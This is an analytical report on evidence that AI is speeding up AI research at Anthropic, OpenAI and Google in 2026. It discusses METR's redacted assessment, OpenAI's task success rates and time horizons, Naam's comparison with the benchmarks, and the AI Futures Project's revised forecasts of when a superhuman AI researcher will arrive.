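METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. One possible factor, raised in the previous section, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

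The public can do little to check the 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

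Anthropic has an interest in how much AI speeds up its research, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for faster progress. Progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

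A figure below two keeps a company under its own threshold, but a high figure may impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is therefore hard to guess whether any bias would raise or lower the figure.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study and did not see the redacted evidence. She also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast.

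Suppose that extra training compute and better methods each add 5 points a year to some index. To raise the total from 10 points to 20 while compute still adds 5, better methods have to add 15, three times as much as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that

pace of new methods ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

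With the same compute, tripling the pace then takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labor counted for two thirds of the result and experiments for one third, tripling the pace would take only 5.2 times as much labor. If the shares were reversed, it would take 27 times as much. The staff's figure is an impression, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

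### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives more detail about individual tasks. OpenAI analysed the work that its research staff gave to coding agents, using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

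In November it published a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's time-horizon formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons. The results below assume that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints.

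| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as horizons on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely moved. In March, each doubling in task length halved an agent's odds of success, but by October it cut them by only about 37%, so the agents had improved most on long tasks. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they are extrapolated to tasks of a quarter of an hour from data on tasks of 2 hours or more. Two dates are also too few to show whether growth is exponential.

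The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Even so, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on 4- to 8-hour tasks is compatible with that claim, because an intern works under direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention.

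The effect appears smaller at Google. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, describes a report that Gemini 4 performs worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggest. Google disputes this.

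### What researchers choose to delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent and presumably avoid the ones they expect it to fail, so success rates on delegated tasks are probably higher than they would be on all research tasks. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

Selection can also hide progress, because people hand over harder work as agents improve. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks within each length band also got harder, OpenAI's success rates understate how much the agents improved.

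Leaving out uncertain outcomes also makes the true success rate harder to know. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the classifier can judge only 60, of which 30 succeeded. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. Open-ended research is probably over-represented among the excluded tasks because it is the hardest to judge.

Companies also count activity, which is easier to measure than success but is weaker evidence of progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the compute available to run them. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain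 in productivity.

None of these records isolates the effect of novelty. An agent might fail to write working code for running a model because the system was unfamiliar, because it didn't notice a change, or because the task was hard. To tell these causes apart, a company would have to record when something unexpected happened during a task and whether the agent noticed and adapted, as SAIL-ON's evaluators did.

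### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that these records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He used models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's scale, then compared the estimates with the 80% horizons observed inside OpenAI and Google, using the Gemini 4 Argon model card for Google. He also tested the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

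| Predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI of the company's own model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Estimated from the highest ECI on 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The horizon in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies observed horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

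The first of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong index for this purpose. METR's results give this objection some support. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for 50% success. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is for 80% success, and an 80% horizon should be shorter than a 50% one. If it were a quarter as long, as for the hypothetical AI in the section on time horizons, it would be about 7 hours, and the ratio of 133 would fall to about 34. This correction is rough because METR used a new set of tasks, but it suggests that much of the largest gap comes from the extrapolation.

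Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with estimates for their own models. It could explain why the ratios are about four times as large when Naam uses the best model from any company. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing success rates by task length. Anthropic does report that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but that figure can't be converted into a horizon without task lengths.

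Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, which no human could do either. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each band were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If half were impossible, it would be about 4.5 hours, still short of the 6 or 7 hours that Naam's ratio of 33 implies. Impossible tasks probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

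The method of estimating human time may matter more than any of these. METR measures how long newcomers take, and on METR's own code they took about 10 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, a difference of that size could by itself reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

Naam's central point still holds after these corrections. A manager who sees a horizon of many hours on METR's chart should not expect AI to finish jobs of that length on its own. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, and ratios like 33 and 41 are more precise than the measurements justify.

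### Why the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the year's company data. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason for their new forecast. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 gives about 0.7, which matches the extra 0.7 in their estimate.

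The speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance of one that large by November 2026. It is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecasters mainly predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

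| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research gains per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
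| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. If AECI exaggerates the acceleration, or if a change in training methods caused more of it than METR thinks, several forecasts would move later together. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. When they also required their full model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, its prediction moved later.

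### Where the two sides part

Naam and the AI Futures Project both think AI is improving quickly, and both prefer evidence from inside companies to forecasts based on benchmarks alone. Naam accepts METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, though he calls the redactions irresponsible. But the main published evidence for that speed-up, AECI, is built from benchmarks, so his complaint that tests favour tidy work applies to it too.

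They disagree mainly about how reliable agents need to be for research. Suppose an engineer gives an agent ten 2-hour tasks and spends 10 minutes checking each result. If the agent succeeds at half of them, it saves 10 hours of work, and the checking takes 1 hour 40 minutes. Agents with an 80% horizon of a few minutes can therefore speed up research considerably, as long as people can spot failures quickly. METR's finding and Naam's are compatible, because METR measured how fast models were improving and Naam compared how much they could reliably do alone.

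Replacing the researchers is a harder test, since nobody would be left to catch the failures. Suppose an AI researcher has to manage tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours. At the rates calculated above, OpenAI's 50% horizon would reach that length in about two and a half years, in 2029, and its 80% horizon in more than 14 years. To reach it by the end of 2027, the 80% horizon would have to double roughly every six weeks. The AI Futures Project expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, but Naam sees no sign of this in OpenAI's data.

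Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing its agents' success rates by task length, measured the same way as OpenAI's. If its 80% horizon were many hours and rising fast, the forecasts for 2027 would look much more plausible. If it were only minutes, like OpenAI's, Anthropic would have doubled its pace with agents that still needed constant supervision, and replacing researchers would be a much larger step than the speed-up suggests.
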